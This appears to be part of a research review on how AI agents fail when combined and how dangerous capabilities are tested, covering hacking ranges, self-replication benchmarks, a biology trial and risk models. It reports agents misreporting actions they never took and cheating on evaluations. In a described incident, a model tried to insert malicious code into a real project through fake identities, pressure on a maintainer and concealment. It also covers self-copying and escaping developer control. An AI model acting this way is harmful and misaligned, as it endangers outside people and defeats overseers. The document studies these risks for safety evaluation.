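*MASIF* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to label what it calls implicit failures in 1,828 logs, more than half of them from Cemri and colleagues' collection. Two people who then audited 45 of the logs found 21 failures that the model had missed, but only five of these were found by both people independently. Counts of failures therefore depend on which model or person labels the logs.

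The kinds of failure also depend heavily on the system. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) sorted the failures of three systems by hand. Incorrect code accounted for 48% of failures in AutoGen-Code and 46% in SWE-Agent, both of which write programs. It accounted for none in RCLAgent, which mostly failed by missing critical evidence or making faulty queries.

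*Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied all 14 labels to failed runs of agents that can consult a stronger model. On software repair, checking failures were common under every arrangement. Agents also frequently ignored the advice when they had not chosen to ask for it. In Cemri and colleagues' logs, ignoring another agent's input had made up only 0.2% of failures. Poor checking seems to be a persistent problem, but the percentages from one collection of logs do not reliably predict those in another.

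### Failures that developers report

Most of these logs come from benchmark tasks, which run under controlled conditions. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, studied failures recorded on GitHub, where programmers share code and discuss its faults. They extracted 1,196 failures from 229 projects, in records up to mid-2025, and compared them with 397 described in research papers.

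| Type of failure | Research papers (%) | GitHub (%) |
|---|---|---|
| An external tool or service failed | 2.8 | 26.3 |
| The agent misused a tool | 2.8 | 14.9 |
| The input had the wrong format | 0.0 | 5.4 |
| The agent planned badly | 8.1 | 0.7 |
| The agent misinterpreted what it perceived | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Researchers and developers probably notice different failures. A tool that stops responding usually produces an error message that a developer can copy into a report, while a bad plan may lead only to a disappointing result. Li and colleagues warn that neither column shows how common these failures are in use.

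The GitHub records show that developers encounter many failures that no test of the model would reveal. Li and colleagues attributed 47.5% of the recorded failures to causes outside the agent. For example, an agent's request may fail because the service is down or because its owner has changed the format it accepts.

Even a complete record of failures wouldn't give each component's success rate, because a developer would also have to count the successes. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 tool calls and 50 final checks in a week, and 20 of the calls and ten of the checks go wrong. Tool calls account for two thirds of the failures, but they succeed 98% of the time, while the checks succeed only 80% of the time. These rates would still describe how each component did on the inputs it received from the rest of the system, not how it would have done alone.

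Li and colleagues assigned each failure to one main location in the agent's work, which is often a matter of judgement. A second person independently labelled 150 of the GitHub failures and agreed with the original labels at a kappa of 0.65 to 0.71. Sometimes no single component is at fault. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that components' outputs can each be valid but conflict when combined.

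### Newer agents with private information

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs with models including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Each agent acted for a different person or organisation and had its own documents and tools. It could look up the other agents in a directory and message them, but it couldn't open their files. The agents shared a goal in some tasks, such as assembling a legal document, and negotiated against each other in others. The researchers compared what agents said with records of what happened on each agent's machine.

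Lead agents often contacted nobody, even though they had the directory. They were much more likely to contact other agents if the task named the documents those agents held. In one antitrust case, an agent wrote that it hadn't reviewed an expert's report and a spreadsheet because they were "not provided", but it had never asked the agents that had them. A test that tells the agent where to find the missing document won't detect this failure.

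Shekkizhar and colleagues also found no run in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source. This was partly because many of the sources were private, but an agent could still have asked for the document or the exact wording.

The study uses 20 different kinds of failure and tasks that deliberately separate the information agents need, so it isn't a direct repeat of the work by Cemri and colleagues. It shows that newer models still have trouble working together, but because of these differences it doesn't show whether they have less trouble than older ones.

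### Five failures at the joins

Across these studies, similar failures recur where one part of a system hands work to another.

Agents lose track of what they have already done. Albayaydh and colleagues describe logs of long programming sessions in which agents re-read files they had already processed and repeated tool calls that had failed. More storage alone may not solve this, because in a study of web agents that Albayaydh and colleagues review, the agents stopped pursuing the goal and repeated the same steps even when the relevant information was still in the text the model could read. Shekkizhar and colleagues found a similar problem in teams of agents, where agents kept asking for material after others had replied that it was unavailable, and some of those teams never submitted anything.

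Even correct information is unusable in the wrong format. In a run that Cemri and colleagues describe, a supervising agent told a second agent to log in to a phone app with an email address and password. The second agent read in the app's documentation that the username was a phone number, but tried the email address anyway. When the login failed, it asked the supervisor for the correct username without mentioning the format. The login attempts kept failing, and the agents did not complete the task. Cemri and colleagues classify this as withheld information, but the label can depend heavily on which part of the exchange one blames.

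Format errors can also stop a team of agents before it begins work. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, a system in which a model must first list a set number of agents in a required format. With a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B, format errors caused 53% of the incorrect results on one general-knowledge test and 57% on a mathematics test. Stronger models may make fewer such errors, but the much more capable coding agents in the fly study made them too.

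Some agents report the result of an action they haven't taken. In a customer-service task in the study by Shekkizhar and colleagues, an agent recorded a request as pending because a tool "did not issue records", although it had not yet called the tool. The telephone agent in τ-Voice made the same kind of mistake when it claimed to have changed a shipping address. Developers can find such errors by comparing each claim with the log of tool calls.

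Agents also accept each other's results without checking them properly. In a study by Shekkizhar and colleagues, one agent said it had no access to the web because its browser tool was switched off, although it could have fetched pages with a command-line script. Other agents accepted false claims of this kind and stopped trying. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of forecasting agents that gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier stages had found any substantial evidence.

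A reviewing agent doesn't always catch errors. ChatDev wrote a chess program that passed every round of review but allowed illegal moves. The reviewing agent had made only superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled, and hadn't tested the program against the rules of chess.

Time limits cause failures when one part stops before another has finished. Lead agents in the study by Shekkizhar and colleagues routinely submitted their work while still waiting for replies, and did so more often in larger teams. The messaging software gave them no way to tell whether another agent was still working, which would make waiting worthwhile, or the conversation had stalled.

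Other systems limit the number of rounds instead of the time. Reaching this limit accounted for 17% of AutoGen-Code's failures, which would fit five failures out of 29. A higher limit would have helped only if the agents were still making progress when the runs were stopped.

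## Dangerous abilities tested in parts and as whole tasks

Governments and AI companies test new models for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Cybersecurity offers the best comparison between component tests and whole-task tests, because an agent can attempt a complete attack on a simulated network without hurting anyone. Whole-task tests are harder to arrange for an AI system copying itself across the internet, and in biology they need laboratories and volunteers.

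### The first simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests hacking ability both in parts and as whole tasks. In its isolated challenges, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in one target to retrieve hidden text. There are 95 of these challenges, at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

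AISI tests whether an agent can carry out a complete intrusion in a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a small, weakly defended company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" adds industrial equipment. "Zero Energy" is the newest and hardest range, and its defences follow much of the advice that security experts give to companies.

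| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Full completions | Typical run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 16 of 32 steps |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 steps |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | – |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | – |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | – |
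| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | – |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

Before April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level isolated challenges. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model was also the first to complete The Last Ones.

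No simple rule connects the 73% with three completions in ten. If each of the 32 steps were as hard as an expert challenge and the model had one try at each, the series rule would predict about one completion in 24,000 attempts. Most steps are presumably easier, and the model could retry after a failure.

The steps can't all have been equally hard either. If they had been, and each run had ended at its first failure, three completions in ten would imply a success rate of about 96% per step, and the seven failed runs would have completed about 12 steps on average. They completed about 18. A few difficult steps late in the attack probably stopped most of them, and an average over many separate challenges is a poor guide to performance on those few steps.

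Mythos Preview also showed little sign of being ahead of its rivals on the isolated challenges. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* reports that it completed over 85% of those at the second-easiest level, similar to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. But on The Last Ones it averaged six more steps than Opus 4.6. The models' scores on the easy challenges may have been too close to the maximum to show a difference.

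Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's hardest challenges and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, slightly below the figure AISI had published earlier in April. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who doubted Anthropic's alarm because the two models had similar scores on many cyber benchmarks. GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones as often as the first version of Mythos Preview had. But only the newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, so similar component scores predicted similar results on only one of the two ranges.

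A model's completion rate depends heavily on the cyber range. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* reported in October 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in half of the challenges on the benchmark's own ranges. The same model never completed another range, The Last Ones.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The range simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate network areas for its offices, administrators and researchers. The agent has to gain administrative control of the research area. The builders had planted weaknesses in earlier ranges that formed a route to the goal, but they planted none in Zero Energy, so nobody knew in advance that a route existed.

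OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra has only 11 completed runs because an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, but not with the 30% to 60% that the best models achieved on a much easier network in the spring.

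The agents received only the goal. To reach it, they formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, tested them, combined what they learned from different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges. An isolated challenge reveals where the weakness is, or at least that there is one. Zero Energy also tested whether the model could decide where to look.

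Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a real company with similar defences. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which are meant to block such requests in public use. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI system watched the network or responded to the attack. One Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.

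A mistake in the router's settings also gave the agents more access than AISI intended, letting them reach protected internal services without first breaking into an outward-facing machine. This effectively supplied the result of the first stage, much as an oracle substitution would. The completion rates therefore apply to the attack after that stage, and the rate for the full attack as designed could be lower.

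Other differences from a real network could make the test easier or harder than a real attack. Zero Energy had no cloud services, which most organisations now use, and Zorz notes that it also lacked real users and the old, neglected equipment that companies accumulate. Users and old equipment often give attackers a way in. AISI adds that larger budgets, a better harness or a human helper could improve these results.

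Of these conditions, the lack of active defenders matters most for the theory of compounding errors. Suppose an attack has ten stages, and each attempt at a stage succeeds 30% of the time. With one attempt per stage, the attack almost never works. With up to twenty attempts per stage, it works 99% of the time, because a failed attempt only uses up time and money. Now suppose each failed attempt also has a 5% chance of alerting a defender who throws the attacker out. The success rate falls to about 33%. An agent that makes many mistakes can therefore be reliable on an undefended network but fairly unreliable when defenders are watching. Zero Energy can't show how large that difference would be for either Astra model.

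### Did the component scores give warning?

By May 2026, AISI's isolated tests were too easy to measure further progress. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates, as METR does, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In February, AISI had calculated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did so well that the estimate had almost no upper limit. On every attempt, Mythos Preview completed all six of the tasks that take people more than eight hours. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and completed the sixth after AISI removed the limit on text.

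AISI had set that limit low, at 2.5 million tokens per task, to keep results comparable over time. The typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times as many. A test with a low token limit can miss what a model achieves by working for longer. AISI also found that models on the ranges were still making progress when they reached its limit of 100 million tokens.

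Harder tests gave a clearer signal. The security company Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol before AISI published its Zero Energy results. The FrontierCyber test asks models to find unknown weaknesses in real software and hardware, and CyScenarioBench asks them to carry out attacks from start to finish. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) |
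|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14 | 63 |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15 | 30 |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17 | 39 |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0 | 0 |
| CyScenarioBench | 27 | 59 |

GPT-6 Astra also solved 20 of Irregular's 22 narrower challenges at least once. SecurityWeek reports that in OpenAI's own tests it got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known weaknesses into working attacks.

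These scores suggested a large improvement, and OpenAI drew that conclusion early. In August it delayed Astra's release because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level. One way for a model to reach that level is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. Zero Energy tested something close to this three months later.

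But no one would have predicted from these scores a jump from no completions to eleven out of eleven. On Irregular's own start-to-finish test, GPT-6 Astra still failed about two attempts in five, and it solved no Elite challenge. In June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) had found that the best systems could complete many parts of an attack but were "far from reliable end-to-end attackers". They missed less obvious ways in, their results varied greatly from run to run, and they had trouble with long sequences of steps after breaking in. The head of AISI, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected Zero Energy to last much longer.

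The component scores were a good warning that attacks on better-defended networks were coming, but a poor guide to when they would come and how reliably they would succeed. Part of the reason is that small gains on each step greatly improve performance on long tasks. AISI also reported the results as a count of full completions, which doesn't show how close GPT-5.6 Sol came to finishing. A modest improvement could explain the whole jump if Sol usually stopped one step short, but if it usually stopped at the beginning, Astra must have gained several abilities at once. On The Last Ones, the average number of steps completed had shown that models were getting closer before any of them finished.

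General ability may be as useful a warning of hacking skill as any cyber test. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking skill increasingly comes as a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy. AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, close to the 4.2 months it calculated from METR's results on software tasks. However, both trends were fitted to past models, and AISI found it unclear whether the spring models were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

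### Copying itself, in 20 pieces

An AI system that could copy itself to new computers and keep running there would be hard to shut down. Testing this as a whole task would risk letting it happen. AISI therefore divided the task into parts for *RepliBench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting emerging replication abilities. The researchers identified four things a self-copying agent would have to do: obtain money and computing power, get hold of its own model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), install a copy on new machines, and keep that copy running. They wrote 86 tasks in 20 groups to test these abilities.

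Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of five models, passed the researchers' threshold in 15 of the 20 task groups, and in 9 when only the hardest version of each task was counted. Models could rent cloud computers, write programs that spread themselves, and copy weights out of systems with simple security. They had trouble passing the identity checks that banks and cloud companies use and setting up copies that would keep running reliably.

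The threshold was generous, because a model passed a group if it had more than a 50% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. A model that succeeds on 7% of single attempts can meet that. An agent may realistically get repeated attempts at writing a program, but a provider that detects a false identity may close the account. The benchmark also tested each part from a starting point the researchers supplied, so it didn't test whether an agent could use the money from one task to rent the computers for another.

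The researchers judged that the models posed no credible threat of replicating themselves, but that the ability could soon emerge if models improved at the missing parts or had human help. They were right not to treat 15 groups out of 20 as three quarters of the way to replication, because an agent that can't pay for a computer can't install anything on it. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI put success rates on such tests at about 60%, up from 5% in 2023.

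Before RepliBench, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) tested self-replication as a whole task. It reported that one open model created a working copy of itself in 50% of trials and another did so in 90%. Both models already had access to their own weights and to a suitable computer, so they could skip most of what RepliBench tests. Interpreting a whole-task success therefore requires knowing how much of the task the testers had already done.

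### Novices in the laboratory

In biology, the main worry is that AI could help people do work they couldn't do alone. The integrated system is a person and a model, and the person has to do the physical work, but a question-and-answer benchmark tests only the model.

Models have outscored experts on test questions. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025) contains 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, many with images. Expert virologists scored about 22% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. AISI also found that models beat experts with doctorates at answering questions and at working out why an experiment had failed.

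*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of whether this knowledge helps beginners do laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together stand in for a virology workflow. One group used language models and the internet, and the other used the internet alone.

Four people with AI help (5.2%) completed the workflow, compared with five (6.6%) without it. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, but even this could be due to chance. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

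These results are stronger evidence against a very large benefit from the models of that time than against a moderate one. When so few people finish, a trial of this size can easily miss a real effect. To have a good chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, the researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as they had.

The trial and the benchmark also measure different things, so the trial doesn't show that the benchmark was wrong. In the Virology Capabilities Test, an expert has already noticed the problem, photographed it and written a clear question. A beginner may not notice the problem, may describe it badly, or may carry out good advice clumsily. Other component tests also rely on clean inputs, but here the unreliable component is a person. A model that watched through a camera or asked better questions might help more.

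The trial is good evidence that models with expert-level scores in mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. But those models are now well over a year old, and the cyber results show that a lot can change in less time. The trial is therefore weak evidence of what beginners could do with the models of December 2026.

### Attacks that nobody had set

In July 2026, a test of hacking ability inside a simulated network led to attacks on people outside it. AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges, for a total of 122 runs, and gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

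Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by an agent running Mythos 5. It tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project, which might then have spread the code to other people's software. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project and created false identities to pressure one of them into accepting the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people so that they or their AI coding tools would run them.

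The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun on 25 July.

Nobody had designed a test of this behaviour. The agent combined research, deception, programming and persistence over several days to pursue a goal it had received for a different purpose. A range that records only whether the agent reached the target would miss what it did along the way. The attempt failed, so it is weaker evidence of ability than the completions of Zero Energy. But AISI judged the margin narrow in several cases, because vigilant people, rather than technical barriers, had stopped the agents.

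The conditions made this behaviour more likely. AISI had switched off misuse filters and hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents also went beyond the intended task in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI couldn't establish when the agent understood that its actions were real. It found no attempt to break out of the secure environment, since the internet connection was open.

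One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. Besides being dangerous, this undermines success rates over repeated runs, which are valid only if one run can't help the next. In the same month, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Some passes on isolated challenges may therefore reflect a model's ability to find a shortcut rather than the skill the challenge was meant to measure.

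Other companies had similar incidents. Mobile Europe reports that an OpenAI agent hacked an AI startup during testing and that Anthropic's Claude hacked three organisations. Anthropic later counted four incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but they were connected to the internet by mistake. It concludes that the models discounted evidence that the systems they hacked were real.

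Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. A model that fails on a hardened test range may therefore still be able to break into a carelessly defended company. Martin also reported in late September that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but that no comparable rise in cyberattacks had appeared.

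Tests of a model's willingness to attempt such attacks can conflict as much as tests of its ability to carry them out. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra far less inclined than GPT-5.6 Sol to get around safety restrictions. But in simulations that AISI described in September, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models.

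## What can be inferred about risk from component scores

Testers often have to judge how dangerous a model is without seeing it attempt the harmful task, because testing the whole task would be too slow, expensive or dangerous. They may then argue from component scores that an agent can or can't do the task, but either argument needs premises beyond the scores.

### When a component is missing

The argument that an agent can't do some harm usually has this form:

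1. The harm requires a certain component.
2. The agent lacks that component.
3. No tool, person or other model will supply it.
4. Therefore the agent can't do the harm.

If a task requires a component that a model can't perform, the model can't complete the task. This inference doesn't require a theory of how components combine. RepliBench applied it to self-copying agents in 2025, because models had trouble passing the identity checks needed to rent computers.

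But an agent may not need to pass an identity check, because it could install a copy of itself on a computer it has broken into. Models broke into real companies' systems in the summer of 2026. Testers tend to list the steps a person would take, and an agent may find another route. For example, two models found a route through AISI's Zero Energy network, though nobody had planned one.

The second premise is hard to establish with a small test. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a success rate of 26%, because a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. To rule out a success rate above 1% with the same confidence, testers would need to see about 300 failures in a row.

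A low score may also reflect poor *elicitation*, meaning that the tools, instructions and training testers gave the model did not bring out its best performance. In the test by Guan and colleagues, changing only the interface lowered GPT-5 mini's score by 34 points. Gorinova and colleagues add that developers may have trained a model to use tools in a particular way, so a given harness can suit it badly. Attackers can keep looking for a better harness after testers stop, for as long as the model is available.

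The third premise fails if somebody helps. A criminal with genuine identity papers could open the bank account for the agent. Another model can help too, even if both models seem safe. Richard and colleagues describe an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker tried to get harmful output from two models. The attacker succeeded less than 3% of the time with either model alone, but 43% of the time by combining them.

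The argument is strongest when every known route needs the component and the agent fails even an easy test of it under good elicitation. It is also stronger if anyone who could supply the component would have little use for the agent. For example, an experienced virologist could supply the laboratory skills that beginners lacked in the 2025 trial, but would also need less of the model's advice.

### When every component is present

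The argument that an agent can do the harm is similar:

1. The harm requires certain components.
2. The agent has all of them.
3. An agent that has them all can combine them in the real task.
4. Therefore the agent can do the harm.

Much of the evidence on integrated agents counts against the third premise. In the fly study, for example, coding agents did far worse at the same stages when they had to build the whole analysis.

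The second premise depends on where testers set the pass mark. An agent could meet RepliBench's generous threshold for each of ten abilities and still almost never manage all ten in a row. The list of components may also be incomplete. Isolated hacking challenges, for example, usually don't test whether an agent can decide where to look.

These objections show that a full set of passed component tests doesn't prove an agent dangerous. They don't show that the agent is safe.

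### Why an integration gap is weak reassurance

Suppose a harmful task has ten stages, and an agent succeeds at each of them 95% of the time in component tests. By the series rule, it should complete the whole task 60% of the time. In the real task, it succeeds at each stage only 80% of the time, so it completes the whole task 11% of the time. This integration gap of 49 points is less reassuring if the agent can start again after a failure. If its attempts are independent, it has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts.

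In general, if one attempt succeeds with probability q, at least one of m independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ. For a ten-stage task, this gives:

| Success per stage | Success in one attempt | At least one success in 20 | Attempts needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.006 | 0.11 | 380 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 21 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | over 0.999 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | over 0.999 | 1 |

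A company couldn't sell a telephone agent that fails on 89 of 100 calls, because every failure affects a customer. But a thief who breaks into one company in twenty may be satisfied, since he loses little more than computing time on the other nineteen attempts. If each attempt cost as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run on Zero Energy, twenty would cost about $3,400.

The gap between component and integrated performance can also close quickly. Raising the success rate per stage from 80% to 95% makes a single attempt more than five times as likely to succeed. A better harness might be enough to achieve that, and on Zero Energy one new model was enough.

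Retrying helps less when a failure alerts the defenders. Suppose each failed attempt has a probability d of getting the attacker shut out for good, and nothing else limits the number of attempts. The chance of eventual success is then

q / (q + (1 − q)d)

With 80% success per stage, q is 0.107. The attacker eventually succeeds 71% of the time if d is 5%, but only 19% of the time if d is 50%.

An agent gets only one attempt at some steps. For example, if it tries to escape its developers' control and fails, it may reveal what it was doing, and the developers can then retrain it or shut it down.

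An agent may also fail for the same reason every time. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, for example, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the tasks it always failed are beyond its ability, retrying would not raise its success rate much above two thirds.

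In the ten-stage example, an 11% success rate might mean that the agent always succeeds against 11% of companies and never against the rest. Twenty attempts on one randomly chosen company would then have the same 11% chance of success as a single attempt. But one attempt on each of twenty randomly chosen companies would still succeed at least once about 90% of the time. Retrying is therefore most useful to attackers who don't care who their victim is.

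### When component evidence carries over

Engineers routinely test parts first and then test only what is new when they join them. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 testing practices to assess how well they would work for military agents, and identified two conditions for this approach. First, a component must behave inside the system much as it did in its own test, so that testers can put limits on any difference and trace it to how they joined the parts. Second, testers must know how the components interact, or they can't work out the system's behaviour from its parts.

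In ordinary software, engineers specify in advance what one part will send to another. Agents write their messages to each other as they run, so an agent may receive inputs unlike any in its tests. Memory causes further trouble. Richard and colleagues imagine a system that tracks a military situation from one watch to the next. It passes on its own inferences mixed with observations, and the incoming officer can't tell them apart. The software hasn't changed since it passed the tests, but it now acts on information it didn't have then.

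The Towers of Hanoi system built by Meyerson and colleagues comes close to meeting both conditions, because every call to the model had a short input in the same format. An agent breaking into an unfamiliar network meets neither condition.

Richard and colleagues suggest measuring the integration gap directly, by running the same scenarios with the agents organised in different ways and comparing each arrangement's results with those predicted from the component tests. This takes many runs, because differences between arrangements can be small. They cite a finding that the reported effects of seven of ten recent schemes for coordinating agents were smaller than the normal variation between runs. They also describe a rule that would reopen the safety assessment whenever someone adds or replaces an agent.

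These conclusions come from the general properties of agents and published testing methods, not from tests of military systems in use. The two conditions matter for failed component tests as well as passed ones. An agent that fails when tested alone may succeed in a system where another agent checks its work.

### Component tests in safety frameworks

AI companies' safety frameworks usually consist of if-then rules, according to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025). If a test shows that a model has reached a certain level of a dangerous ability, the company must add certain protections. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework called for "early warning evaluations", and OpenAI's 2025 framework called for automated tests first, then closer study of models that crossed a set score.

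Component tests can give earlier warning than whole-task tests. If a new model raises success at each of ten stages from 60% to 70%, its chance of completing the whole task rises only from 0.6% to 2.8%. Ten whole-task runs would have a 94% chance of showing no successes for the old model and a 75% chance for the new one. With 100 component tasks per stage, testers would see a clear difference, with about 600 successes out of 1,000 for the old model and 700 for the new one.

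Companies also use low scores to rule out danger, relying on the missing-component argument. This works only while models still fail the tests. Once a model passes nearly all the easier tests, the company has to run harder ones or assume the model has the ability. OpenAI was in this position with GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability in August 2026.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to define risk levels in advance, based at least partly on what a model can do, and to allow a safety margin. The code accepts question sets and benchmarks as evidence, along with simulations, attempts to misuse the model and studies of how much it helps people. It also asks developers to elicit a model's capabilities as well as realistic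 attackers could, which addresses one weakness of using a low score to rule out danger.

Murray and colleagues object that if-then rules never measure the risk itself, so a company can't tell how much its protections reduce the risk or whether they are sufficient. Testing each ability separately also leaves out how abilities interact and how attackers and their targets behave.

### From benchmark scores to expected damage

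Murray and colleagues instead estimated the damage that attacks would cause. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, dividing each into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. For each, they estimated the number of attackers, how often each attacker tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a success causes. Together these give the expected damage per year.

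Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 attackers each try the ten-stage attack ten times a year, and each success causes $50,000 of damage. At 80% success per stage, the expected damage is about $5.4 million a year. At 95%, it is about $30 million. The success rate isn't enough by itself to estimate the damage, because AI could also double the damage by letting each attacker try twice as often.

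Expert judgement links the benchmark scores to the risk estimates. For one kind of attack, nine security experts estimated how much AI would help attackers if it could solve particular tasks from Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of hacking skill. They discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. Language models playing the part of experts produced estimates for many more cases. Simulations then drew random values from the estimates to show how uncertain the overall estimate was.

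In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time increased the expected damage. AI that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks would increase it considerably more. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but argue that publishing them lets critics identify the estimates they disagree with.

The method requires knowing how success at isolated challenges translates into success at a step of a real attack. Component tests don't measure this, so the method relies on expert judgement, which adds no new evidence. It also assumes that attackers would take the steps it models. Finally, the model keeps the link between scores and risk fixed, although a better harness or better defences would change how much risk a given score indicates.

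The human experts' estimates varied more for harder benchmark tasks, which matter most for judging future models. They also varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities of success. The language models' probability estimates were similar to the experts', but their estimates of how much AI would increase the quantities were often lower.

A risk model doesn't have to treat the steps as independent. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Murray et al., 2026) uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event can depend on others. It sketches one for phishing, where the chance that an employee opens a malicious email depends on how well the AI writes and how well the company filters its email. Such a network can represent dependence between steps, but researchers still need data or experts to supply the probabilities.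 The phishing network is only an illustration so far.

### Whole tasks and partial progress

A test of the whole task doesn't assume that components combine, but it takes much more work to build. Zero Energy took five months, and its results apply to one undefended network. A whole-task test also gives little warning when success is rare, since an agent with a 3% success rate will usually fail all ten runs.

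Scoring partial progress gives more information from the same runs than recording only success or failure, as it did on the 32 steps of The Last Ones. But an average can hide whether an agent ever finishes. An agent that always stops after step 16 has the same average as one that completes all 32 steps in half its runs and none in the other half. Only the second is dangerous today, so testers should report the distribution as well as the average.

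Partial scores also give equal credit for steps of unequal difficulty, and an agent can complete most of the steps but fail the one that matters. Testers have to list the steps in advance, so an agent that takes an unexpected route may get no credit for it.

### METR's time horizons

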